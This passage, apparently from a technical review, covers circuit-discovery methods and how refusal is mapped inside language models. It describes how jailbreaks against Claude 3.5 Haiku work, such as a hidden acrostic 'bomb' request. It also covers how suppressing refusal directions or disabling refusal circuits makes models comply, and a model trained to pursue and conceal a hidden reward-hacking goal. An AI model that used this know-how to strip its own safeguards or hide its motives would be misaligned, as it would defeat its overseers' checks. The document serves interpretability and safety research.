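In the clean run, a = 2 and b = 3, so m = 5. In the corrupt run, a = 1 and b = 0. For a, the estimate is (1 − 2) × 1 = −1, which is correct. For b, the gradient is 2 − 2b/3. At b = 3 this is zero, because the effect of b has levelled off, so the estimate is (0 − 3) × 0 = 0. But patching b lowers m from 5 to 2. A researcher who relied on the estimate would discard b, the more important component.

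Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the two runs. At b = 2.7, 2.1, 1.5, 0.9 and 0.3, the gradients are 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8, and their average is 1.

| Component | True effect of patching | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| b | −3 | 0 | −3 |

The match is exact here because the formula is simple. In a real network, five points give only an approximation. The main variant, EAP-IG, typically blends the input embeddings of the two prompts in five steps and takes the gradients at each step, as *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) describes. Another variant blends the activity at each layer separately, which multiplies the computation by the number of layers.

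Attribution scores can help find circuits even when they are crude estimates of exact patching scores. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that, on one task, they explained only about 27% of the variation in exact patching scores. EAP still recovered circuits better than ACDC, because a search depends mostly on ranking effects in the right order, not on estimating their sizes accurately.

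Integrated gradients correct for curves but not for backups, since they still score each component separately. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) shows that separate scoring can mislead badly, even with exact patching. In GPT-2's circuit for completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", some heads supply the name "Mary" and others back them up. When the researchers patched each group on its own, the backups scored 0.74 and the main heads only 0.14. When they also held randomly chosen later components at their clean values, so that these couldn't compensate, and averaged the results, the main heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

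### Learning which components to keep

Another family of methods tests many components together. Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives each connection a gate g between 0 and 1. The signal through the connection is

g × clean + (1 − g) × corrupt

Training adjusts all the gates at once to keep the output close to the full model's while closing as many gates as possible. After training, researchers round each gate to open or closed. Feng and colleagues trained similar switches to find WildGuard-7B's shortcut.

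*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that Edge Pruning found circuits in GPT-2 with less than half as many connections as those from ACDC or EAP, at equal faithfulness. The method also worked on CodeLlama-13B, a model about 100 times larger than those researchers usually study with automated methods. However, its training takes many forward and backward passes and can settle on a poor solution.

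Vaidyanathan and colleagues' method, JuntaLearner, samples sets of heads, patches the heads in each set together, and makes heads from high-scoring sets more likely to appear in the next sample. The sets start large so that a main head and its backup often fall in the same one, then shrink to help separate the heads that matter from those merely sampled with them. To record every route to refusal, a developer needs this kind of search or a separate search for backups.

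### How the methods compare

Until 2025, most studies used their own tasks and measures, which made the methods hard to compare. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark fixed the prompts, the corrupt versions and the scoring for four tasks: completing sentences with a name, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. It defines faithfulness as

f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

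where C is the circuit, M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. If the full model scores 5, the ablated model 1 and the circuit 4.2, then f is 0.8. The benchmark measures f at circuit sizes from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. One summary score, CMD, is the average distance between f and 1, so lower is better. The table gives CMD for some of the methods.

| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | Llama-3.1 8B, names | Llama-3.1 8B, hard science |
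|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | Too slow | Too slow |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG (blended inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| UGS, a learned-gate method | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | Too much memory | Too much memory |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.76 |

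EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average. Exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen, perhaps because it needs so much computation that the researchers had to use fewer examples, and perhaps because it tests connections separately. The information flow routes method needs no corrupt prompt. It includes a connection when one component's output closely resembles another's input, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* describes it as roughly 100 times faster than ACDC. But resemblance doesn't establish causation, and the method did worse than random scores on two of these five tests.

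A method can get a good CMD score mostly from large circuits. As Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out, the average gives circuits with 50–51% of the connections as much weight as those with 1–2%, although almost any ranking scores well when the circuit includes half the connections. The benchmark's other summary score, CPR, averages f itself, and higher is better. It therefore rewards circuits that favour the correct answer more than the model does. EAP-IG scored 3.20 on the name task in Gemma-2, because a circuit can leave out components that push against the correct answer. Those components would matter in a safety record, because a refusal circuit that omitted everything working against refusal would make the model look safer than it is.

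Later work has improved the scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. One team averaged the scores from three attribution methods and Edge Pruning, which raised CPR on GPT-2's name task to 2.43, against EAP-IG's 1.85. Another team recomputed the scores on resampled data and discarded connections that helped in some samples and hurt in others. This method equalled or improved on EAP-IG's CMD in several tests but did worse on Llama's multiple-choice questions, scoring 0.45 against EAP-IG's 0.14.

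In 2026, JuntaLearner beat the circuits released with *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), another learned method, on CMD and on two new measures: how much of the behaviour disappears when researchers patch the circuit itself, and how much of that effect is left after subtracting the damage to other tasks. These measures are closer to what a safety engineer needs, since a component that supports every task is a poor explanation of refusal. Most methods start afresh for each behaviour, but *MechRL* (2026) trains agents to remove connections, with the aim of reusing that skill on new behaviours.

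A better search method doesn't help if researchers choose the wrong circuit from its results. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits that the same method had found for the same task. The circuit with the better KL divergence was the worse match to human-made reference circuits in 15.9% of pairs from EAP, 20.6% from ACDC and 24.4% from EAP-IG.

### Attribution graphs

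The methods above usually return one circuit for a whole task. *Circuit Tracing* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which describe how a model handles a single prompt and do not need a corrupted version of it. The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder and substitute it for the model's MLPs. In the resulting replacement model, the MLP outputs come from features that people can try to interpret.

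The transcoders don't reproduce the MLPs' outputs exactly, so the researchers correct the errors for the prompt they are studying. At each layer and position, they add an error node equal to the difference between the real MLP's output and the transcoder's. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values from the original run. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that this local replacement model behaves identically to the original, but only on that prompt.

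Freezing these values makes the effect of one feature on the next linear, so the researchers can calculate it directly. The strength of the connection from a source s to a target t is

A = a_s × w

where a_s is the source's activity and w combines the direction that s writes, the frozen paths between the two features, and the direction that t reads. For example, suppose a feature for explosives has activity 4 and its connection to a feature for dangerous requests has w = 0.5. It contributes 2 to the second feature's input. If an error node contributes another 1, a third of that input has no explanation.

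The full graph connects the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible next words. It is too large to read, so researchers prune nodes and connections that have little influence on the output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, for instance, limited the calculation to the 7,500 most influential features before pruning further. People then label the remaining features and look for a plausible chain of steps.

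That chain is a hypothesis about the original model, so the last step is to test it in that model. Researchers inhibit or strengthen a feature and check whether later features and the output change as expected from the graph. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* supports attribution, visualisation and these interventions.

Error nodes still carry a substantial part of the computation. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) tested several transcoder designs on 100 prompts, and its new design did best. That design's completeness score, the share of influence-weighted inputs to nodes that come from features or tokens, was 0.902. Its replacement score, the share of influence from the prompt to the output that never passes through an error node, was only 0.617, because small contributions from error nodes at each step add up over a long chain.

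Anthropic's researchers estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, according to a summary by Knowledge Atlas. This estimate does not measure how often the explanations were correct. The summary also lists two limits that matter for refusal. Because attention is frozen, a graph cannot show why a head attended to one word instead of another, so it could miss a jailbreak that works by diverting attention. Graphs are harder to interpret when a feature's role is to suppress an output, and preventing a harmful answer may depend on such suppression.

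Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on breaking models down completely into interpretable components. The team has since put more effort into work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models' internal activity for misaligned reasoning that they don't put into words.

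## Safety-related circuits that have been mapped

Researchers have partly mapped several circuits relevant to safety. Most of this work concerns refusal in small open models, but one of the most detailed accounts covers a narrow behaviour of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Haiku answers simple multiple-choice questions correctly, but it often picks the wrong option if the user first states a harmful purpose.

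### Wrong answers under harm pressure

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described this effect, which they called "harm pressure", in preliminary research notes in November 2025. They paired each of 129 two-option questions with a statement of harmful intent. Haiku answered every question correctly without the statements, but only 62 (48.1%) with them.

Harm pressure is a poor safeguard because a user with a harmful purpose still gets the right answer about half the time, which is about what guessing would give. A model that reliably withheld dangerous answers would score close to zero. Under a specification that forbids misleading users, the wrong answers would also be safety failures.

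The researchers tested three explanations. One was that the harmful statement changes which option the model represents as true. To test this, they used a feature in Haiku that is normally active on the correct option as a proxy for what the model treats as true. Under harm pressure the feature was weaker, but in 93% of cases it was still more active on the correct option than on the wrong one, so Haiku usually still represents the right answer.

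Under harm pressure, Haiku's "answer selection heads" often attended more to the wrong option than to the correct one. These attention heads carry information from the chosen option to the position where the model answers. If the model had retrieved the right answer and then swapped it for the wrong one in a later step, such as the final MLP, the heads would still have attended mainly to the correct option. Their attention to the wrong option therefore rules out a late swap as the main cause of the wrong answers.

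The remaining explanation was that refusal features interfere with these heads. An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier position, and a higher score means more attention. Both vectors depend on which features are active at their positions, so researchers can split the score approximately into contributions from pairs of features:

score ≈ Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ wᵢⱼ

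Here aᵢ is the activity of feature i at the current position, bⱼ is the activity of feature j at the earlier position, and wᵢⱼ is how strongly the head raises or lowers attention for that pair.

Normally, a feature for needing an answer pairs with the correct-answer feature and raises the correct option's score. Under harm pressure, a feature for detected harm and one the researchers named "refuse-and-redirect" form a competing pair that lowers that score. In ordinary text, refuse-and-redirect is active where an assistant notices harm in a request and offers an alternative. In a typical answer selection head, the interaction between the detected-harm feature and refuse-and-redirect was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs. The interaction between refuse-and-redirect and the correct-answer feature was negligible. The circuit therefore seems to suppress an option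 because it looks harmful, not because it is correct.

In a made-up example, a head gives the correct option a score of 3 and the wrong option a score of 1. Attention is proportional to e^score, so the correct option gets 88% of the two options' combined attention. If the harm pair subtracts 2.5 from the correct option's score, its share falls to 38%, and the head mostly carries the wrong option forward, which can change the answer.

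The researchers then steered these features and measured accuracy on the same 129 questions, with the harmful statements in place.

| Intervention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 48.1% |
| Weaken refuse-and-redirect | 93% |
| Weaken refuse-and-redirect only in the queries of some middle-layer heads | 93% |
| Strengthen harm detection on the wrong option | 81% |
| Weaken harm detection on the correct option | No consistent recovery |

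The narrower intervention on refuse-and-redirect worked as well as the broad one, which is good evidence that the feature acts through those heads.

The last two rows suggest that the account is incomplete. If it were complete, making the correct option look less harmful should work about as well as making the wrong option look more harmful. Goel and colleagues suggest that the model may detect harm with several features across many layers, so weakening one leaves the others intact. They also found that error components (activity missing from their dictionary) interact with refuse-and-redirect in ways they had not worked out.

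Some questions also remain unexplained. The model still answered about 7% of them incorrectly after the best intervention. In a separate measurement, the correct-answer feature was more active on the wrong option in 7% of cases, which the researchers left for later work. They did not report whether the two groups contain the same questions.

### A sample circuit record

The study supplies enough detail to fill in part of a circuit record.

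| Field | Entry | State |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Filled |
| Behaviour | Picks the wrong option when the user states a harmful purpose | Filled |
| Inputs covered | 129 two-option questions with statements of harmful intent | Filled |
| Components | Answer selection heads; features for the correct answer, needing an answer, detected harm, and refuse-and-redirect | Partly filled: other harm features may take part |
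| Connections | Refuse-and-redirect and detected harm lower attention; needing an answer and the correct answer raise it | Partly filled: role of error components unknown |
| Tests passed | Steering restores accuracy to 93% or 81% | Filled |
| Tests failed | Weakening harm detection on the correct option | Filled |
| Origin | Base model still scores 100% under harm pressure | Partly filled: responsible training unknown |
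| Faithfulness, completeness, minimality | None | Empty |
| Error rate on new questions | None | Empty |
| Specification | None | Empty |

The empty fields matter most for a decision about safety. The steering results show that Haiku's wrong answers depend heavily on refuse-and-redirect, but they don't show that the listed components could produce those answers without the rest of the network. The researchers also tested the feature on the same questions they had used to find it, so an engineer would want to test it on new questions before relying on the 93%.

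Outsiders can test predictions based on even a partial record. If the circuit suppresses whichever option looks harmful, Haiku should resist harm pressure on questions where the *wrong* option sounds more dangerous. Checking this requires only new questions and access to the model's answers. The researchers also found similar patterns on other inputs, which could help extend the record. In one, a feature for medical symptoms interacts with refuse-and-redirect when users ask for a diagnosis and the model sends them to a doctor. In another, a user asked for a fake invoice and the model offered a template for a legitimate one.

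### Refusal directions in open models

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in the residual stream controls refusal in open chat models. Suppressing it made models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) later identified several independent directions, as well as multi-dimensional cones in which every direction affects refusal. According to the paper's project page, *The Geometry of Refusal in LLMs*, larger models in the Qwen2.5 family have cones with more dimensions. A record of refusal may therefore need more entries for a larger model.

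Recognising harm and refusing are also partly separate. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a direction for each. Steering along the harmfulness direction could make a model treat harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing whether the model judged the instructions harmful. According to their summary, a model can even refuse a request that it represents as harmless. Conversely, *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, notes that a model may still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak has suppressed its refusal. *HARC* (2026) reports the same separation in five model families. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions diverge most in late layers, and the paper hypothesises that some jailbreaks exploit this divergence.

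A circuit record for refusal should therefore describe recognising harm and refusing as separate steps. If a model complies with a coded request, engineers need to know whether it failed to recognise the harm or recognised it but did not refuse, because the repairs would differ.

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, such as when a request is missing a detail or asks for something they can't do. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Typical values in Gemma-2-9B were only 0.4 to 0.6.

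Yet steering along any of the 11 directions had a similar effect. At high strength, each made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93% of harmless ones. Accuracy stayed near its starting 50% because each extra correct refusal came with roughly one mistaken refusal. The directions differed mainly in the wording they produced. Some led the model to stress that it wasn't human, while others led it to express confusion or cite the law.

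Joad and colleagues used SAE features to explain this. They found a small core of features shared across many kinds of refusal, and many others specific to one subject or style. Suppressing the safety direction left about 30–50% of non-safety refusals in place, so those refusals must rely partly on something else. They studied three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters and make no claim about much larger ones.

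Some of the features that refusal depends on may be inactive when a model refuses. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo et al., 2025) searched for such features using SAEs. In Llama-3.1-8B, 77 of the 110 features found were inactive on the prompts for which they had seemed critical, as were 1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma-2-2B. The intervention failed much more often when it left these inactive features out. The paper concludes that they switch on as backups when other features are suppressed. A record that lists only features active during an ordinary refusal would therefore miss them. The automated labels are another weakness, since they linked most of the features found to punctuation and programming rather than to harm, perhaps because of the text used to generate the labels.

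### Refusal circuits made of heads and neurons

A direction describes a pattern in the model's activity, but not which components produce it. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, looked for those components in six open models. They wrote 51 pairs of prompts that differ by one word, such as "bomb" and "model" in a request to make something from everyday items. They then sorted the components into groups by role:

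- **Harmful detection heads** attend more to the changed word when it makes the prompt harmful.
- **Safety neurons** add to the residual stream in the refusal direction, and seem to pass on and strengthen the signal.
- **Refusal heads** also add to the refusal direction while the model writes its reply.

To test the link between detection and refusal, the researchers patched only the detection heads' output between the harmful and harmless runs and measured how much of the difference in the refusal heads' contribution this explained. In five models, patching harmless output into the harmful run explained 19.5–34.6% of the difference, and the reverse patch explained 39.4–70.6%. In Llama 3, the figures were 0.7% and 18.2%. The detection heads do influence the refusal heads in most of the models, but well over half of the difference measured in the harmful run must depend on something else.

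The detection heads seem to respond specifically to harm. In Qwen3, their average signal was 0.276 on harmful prompts, 0.082 on harmless prompts written to look harmful, and 0.019 on maths problems. Strengthening the circuit raised the share of safe responses to automated jailbreaks from 43.2% to 69.7%, averaged over six models, while accuracy on ordinary benchmarks fell by 1.7 points. However, Mistral's refusals of borderline but harmless prompts rose from 31.6% to 48.3%.

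Chu and colleagues also used a bootstrap test to check whether slightly different data would yield the same components. They drew five random samples, each with 80% of the 51 pairs, and repeated the search on each. They compared the resulting lists by Jaccard overlap, the number of components on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The score ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists.

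| Model | Overlap of refusal heads | Overlap of safety neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.974 | 0.908 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.936 | 0.805 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.948 | 0.863 |
| Guanaco 7B | 0.790 | 0.719 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.942 | 0.883 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.927 | 0.835 |

These scores are high, but the test is fairly easy. Two such samples share about 80% of their prompt pairs, and all the pairs come from one set, so the test doesn't show what a different team would find with its own prompts. The researchers also report no overlap scores for the detection heads. Llama 3 has the highest overlaps of the six models but the weakest link between detection and refusal, which shows that a stable list of components can accompany a doubtful account of how they connect.

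In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) searched for whole circuits and got a very different overlap score. They studied base models, which have not had safety training but already refuse some harmful requests. For every MLP neuron, they trained a switch like those Feng and colleagues used on WildGuard-7B. The aim was to select neurons that would refuse harmful requests on their own, while the rest of the network would comply. The resulting circuits contained under 1% of the model. On harmful requests from a dataset not used in the search, the circuits alone refused every time, while the intact models refused 48% (Llama), 35% (Qwen) and 16% (Mistral).

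This doesn't mean that the circuits copy the models' behaviour. A circuit that reproduced Llama's behaviour would refuse about 48% of these requests, not all of them. The test included only harmful requests, so a circuit that refused everything would also score 100%. The sample was also small. An appendix describes a test on 50 prompts, and 50 refusals in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6% by the sampling formula given earlier.

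Disabling the circuits gives stronger evidence. The table shows how often each model complied with requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The last column shows the results when the researchers instead disabled an equal number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Model | Intact | Refusal circuit disabled | Random neurons disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 48.4% | 91.2% | 49.1% |
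| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32.7% | 88.7% | 64.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 42.1% | 88.1% | 35.2% |

The results for Llama and Mistral are clear, although the Mistral model was instruction-tuned, not a base model. In Qwen, random damage produced more than half the increase that disabling the circuit did. Each figure in the last column also comes from a single random draw, so it is hard to tell how much of Qwen's increase the circuit caused.

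When Yu and colleagues repeated the search independently on the same Llama checkpoint, the circuits overlapped by only 0.26, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 41% of their neurons. This is well above the overlap expected by chance, which is below 0.01, but each search also found many neurons that the others didn't. Chu and colleagues scored components one at a time by a fixed rule, so similar data gave them similar lists. Their high overlaps don't rule out other circuits that can also produce refusals.

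The circuits also changed as the researchers trained Llama to refuse. At each training checkpoint, they searched for the circuit again, starting from the previous checkpoint's circuit. The overlap between neighbouring checkpoints fell from 0.98 to 0.78, and later circuits overlapped with the original by about 0.60. Starting from the previous circuit probably made these overlaps higher than fresh searches would have. A record made before safety training could therefore be out of date by the end of it.

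The researchers also applied safety training to only the circuit's neurons. Averaged over four runs, the trained Llama complied with 5.5% of HarmBench requests, compared with 20.3% when they trained the same number of random neurons. This is good evidence that the circuit matters for refusal. But in one version of the experiment, Llama still complied with 62% of harmful requests written to resemble harmless ones, compared with 64.5% before training.

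### Refusals and a jailbreak in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used attribution graphs to trace how Haiku processes single prompts. In one example, a user asks Haiku to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Haiku will advertise either product alone but refuses the combination, which produces a toxic gas.

The researchers then found a common structure across other prompts. Features for particular dangers, mostly active on the kind of text used in pretraining, feed into general "harmful request" features, mostly active in dialogues. These feed into refusal features. Across 200 harmful prompts, several dozen features consistently influenced refusals. The researchers suggest that the model learns about separate kinds of harm in pretraining, and that fine-tuning connects them to refusal. The *SafeEvo* results complicate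 this account because they indicate that some open models have such connections, already working, before safety training.

In a second case, the jailbreak was a request for bomb-making instructions with the word "bomb" hidden in the first letters of other words. Haiku spelled out the word and began to comply, then refused at the start of its next sentence. According to the graph, separate features produced the letters without combining into the concept of a bomb. That explains why Haiku didn't refuse at once, but not why it continued after writing the word. At that point, two features related to harmful requests were active at only about 30% and 10% of their peak level on a direct request.

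The researchers suspected that Haiku had not connected the word "bomb" with the request to make something. When they activated a "make a bomb" feature on that word, the model could refuse immediately, whereas activating more general bomb features never raised the probability of refusal above 6%. This supports their explanation, but the graph, which held attention fixed, didn't show why the connection failed. Attention seems to have been crucial, because when the researchers turned off features that mark a new sentence, Haiku refused directly with attention held fixed but kept complying when attention could change.

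Chen and Lindsey at Anthropic studied a version of the jailbreak that spelled the word as "B O M B", which Haiku refused. The graph contained no features specifically about *making* bombs, so they predicted that Haiku would also refuse if the user asked how to *detect* one. It did, and its reply wrongly implied that the user wanted to create explosives. The partial map helped them find an unnecessary refusal that they had not been looking for, but they couldn't explain its root cause because much of the input to the harmful-request features came from error nodes.

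Chen and Lindsey also found that some feature descriptions were misleading. In the public dataset used for illustrations, one feature seemed to be about making bombs. In more varied text, it was just as active on a username containing the letters "bomb" and on a bomb emoji. A circuit record should therefore state which data its component descriptions are based on.

### A hidden goal

The *Biology* paper also examines a model that researchers trained to have a hidden goal. Its training data described supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training rewarded the model for exploiting some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them. The model then began to exploit other biases that this training had not rewarded.

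Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that represents the biases. It was active in all 100 short dialogues they tried, whatever the subject. When they removed the dialogue format from the same 100 messages, it was active in only one, a request for a poem. The model had evidently linked the biases to its role as an assistant. Behavioural testers would have seen only occasional odd responses.

Suppressing this feature and related ones reduced the odd behaviour:

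| Behaviour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a verse about the poem itself | About 48% | About 12% |
| Telling a user who asks about law schools to call 911 | 42% | 6% |
| Telling the same user to vote | 56% | 0% |

This is one of the strongest published examples of finding a concealed motive inside a model. But unlike an auditor of an ordinary model, the researchers knew the goal in advance and had the documents that described the biases.

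The bias features also explain only part of the model's biased behavior. When a user asked for the best ingredient to put in soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Suppressing the features changed the answer to "vegetables", but the graph showed stronger routes to "Chocolate" that bypassed them. Training had rewarded this bias directly, and the model had apparently learned a general tendency to suggest chocolate in recipes. A record that listed only the bias features would miss that tendency.

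## Testing whether the documented circuit matches the model

The sample record for Claude 3.5 Haiku has no entries for faithfulness, completeness or minimality, the three standard tests of whether a circuit matches its model. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced all three in a study of a circuit in GPT-2 small. That circuit became the usual test case for later methods.

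### The indirect-object circuit

The circuit performs the name task from earlier sections. When a sentence says that Mary and John go to a store and John gives something away, the circuit supplies "Mary", the indirect object. The score is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the full model scores 3.56 on average and prefers the correct name 99.3% of the time.

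Wang and colleagues proposed that the model finds all the names, discards any that appear twice and outputs the one that is left. They attributed this work to 26 attention heads in seven classes:

| Class | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | Detect that "John" has appeared before |
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the next position |
| Induction heads | Use that information to detect the repetition by a second route |
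| S-inhibition heads | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Copy "Mary" when the name movers are disabled |

The account covers only attention heads, and the researchers left every MLP working. When they instead ablated all the MLPs after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task.

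### Faithfulness

To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with an average. The circuit scored 0.46 below the full model, keeping 87% of its performance. Most researchers now subtract the score of a fully ablated model from both scores before dividing the circuit's by the full model's, as in the benchmark formula given earlier.

A faithful circuit can still omit important heads. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit without the backup and negative name mover heads. Its score differed from the full model's by 0.1, so by this measure it was more faithful than the circuit that included those heads.

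The faithfulness score can also exceed 1, as it did on the benchmark's name task. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one circuit. A score that high is no better than a low one, because the circuit does not behave like the model.

### Completeness and self-repair

A complete circuit includes every component that contributes to the behaviour. One simple check is to ablate the circuit, leave everything else working and measure how much of the behaviour survives. Arora and colleagues use this formula, where m is the score, M the full model, M∖C the model without the circuit and ∅ the fully ablated model:

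completeness = [m(M∖C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Despite the metric's name, a complete circuit scores 0. If the full model scores 5 on the behaviour, the fully ablated model scores 1 and the model without the circuit scores 3, the metric is 0.5, so other components can produce half of the behaviour.

Wang and colleagues used a stricter test, in which the circuit and the model must also respond alike to further damage. If F is the average score, then for every set K of heads in the circuit, this gap should be small:

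|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

To see why this is necessary, suppose head A adds 3 units to the score, and head B adds 3 units only when A is removed.

| Heads removed | A supplies | B supplies | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| A | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing either head alone changes nothing, so an engineer who tests heads one at a time would conclude that neither matters. A circuit with only A has perfect faithfulness, and so does one with only B, even though B does nothing in the intact model. The stricter test shows that the circuit with only A is missing B, because removing K = {A} from both the circuit and the model drops the circuit to 0 while the model stays at 3.

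The circuit's 26 heads have 2²⁶ possible subsets, or about 67 million, which is too many to test them all. Wang and colleagues first tried random sets and whole classes of heads, and found only small gaps. They then built sets one head at a time, choosing heads that widened the gap. This search found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's full score of 3.56. The circuit is therefore incomplete, which the random and whole-class tests alone would not have revealed.

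Self-repair is common in real models. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the score fell by only 5%. They suspected that this was due to dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reported similar compensation in models trained without it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured self-repair on ordinary text in several model families. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct word's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair accounts for the other 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from one token to the next.

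Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of this self-repair to normalisation, a step that rescales the residual stream. Removing a head's output tends to shrink the stream, and normalisation then amplifies what is left. In such cases there may be no backup component to add to the record.

Engineers can look for backups by removing the main components first. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures each head's effect with the main heads present and again with them removed, then ranks heads by how much the effect grows. In the example above, B's effect grows from 0 to 3, while an irrelevant head's effect stays at 0.

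In GPT-2 small, removing the three name movers lowered the score only from 2.57 to 2.29 on Gong and colleagues' prompts, as the eight known backups roughly tripled their direct contribution. The method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that looked only at the intact model. Adding its top eight heads to the circuit of main heads cut one measure of incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. However, using the method requires already knowing which main heads to remove. In tests on several mechanisms, its ranking also correlated only weakly with measured repair (average rank correlation 0.12).

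*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that many backups are counterweights, which respond to the main component all the time rather than switching on when it fails. In the example, B might always supply 3 units minus A's output. A switch and a counterweight give the same scores when A is fully on or fully off. But if a researcher halves A's output to 1.5, a counterweight supplies 1.5, while a switch may still supply nothing.

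Ahmad and colleagues ran this kind of test on true-or-false questions in four models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. They fitted straight lines to components' responses at three signal strengths, and the lines predicted the responses at two intermediate strengths fairly well. Of 81 components, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the main signal. Rushing and Nanda had thought a single explanation of self-repair unlikely, and these results cover a much narrower task than theirs. Still, a record should state how a backup responds to both partial damage and complete removal, since an attack may weaken a component without removing it.

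### Minimality

A minimal circuit contains no unnecessary components. Removing components one at a time is again misleading, because B would look unnecessary in a circuit that contains both A and B. Wang and colleagues therefore looked, for each head v, for some set K whose removal makes v matter:

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

With K = {A}, removing B lowers the score from 3 to 0, so B belongs in the circuit. Every head in the indirect-object circuit had an effect of at least 1% of the model's score. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* points out that a circuit that fails whenever any one component is removed may still work when several are removed together.

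Some circuits may be large. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) found that 79 heads kept only about 60% of the model's score on its task, while 189 heads scored higher than the intact model. Documentation of a refusal circuit should prioritize completeness, because omitting a backup component could lead to an unsafe edit, while including an unnecessary one wastes an engineer's time.

### How the choice of ablation changes the score

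The 87% figure depends heavily on how Wang and colleagues removed the other heads. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) tests the same circuit in different ways.

| Change to the test | Effect on faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use values from another prompt (resampling) instead of averages | Lower |
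| Ablate at every token position, not only at those outside the circuit's specified set | Lower |
| Compute the averages from more prompts | Higher |
| Use only sentences that name John before Mary | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

The last row concerns only arithmetic. Suppose the full model scores 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit scores 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average score by the model's gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Averaging the per-prompt percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%.

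A circuit can also match the model on average but differ greatly from it on individual prompts, because its overshoots and undershoots cancel out. Miller and colleagues found some prompts on which the circuit recovered tens of thousands of per cent of the model's score, which usually means that the model's own score was close to zero.

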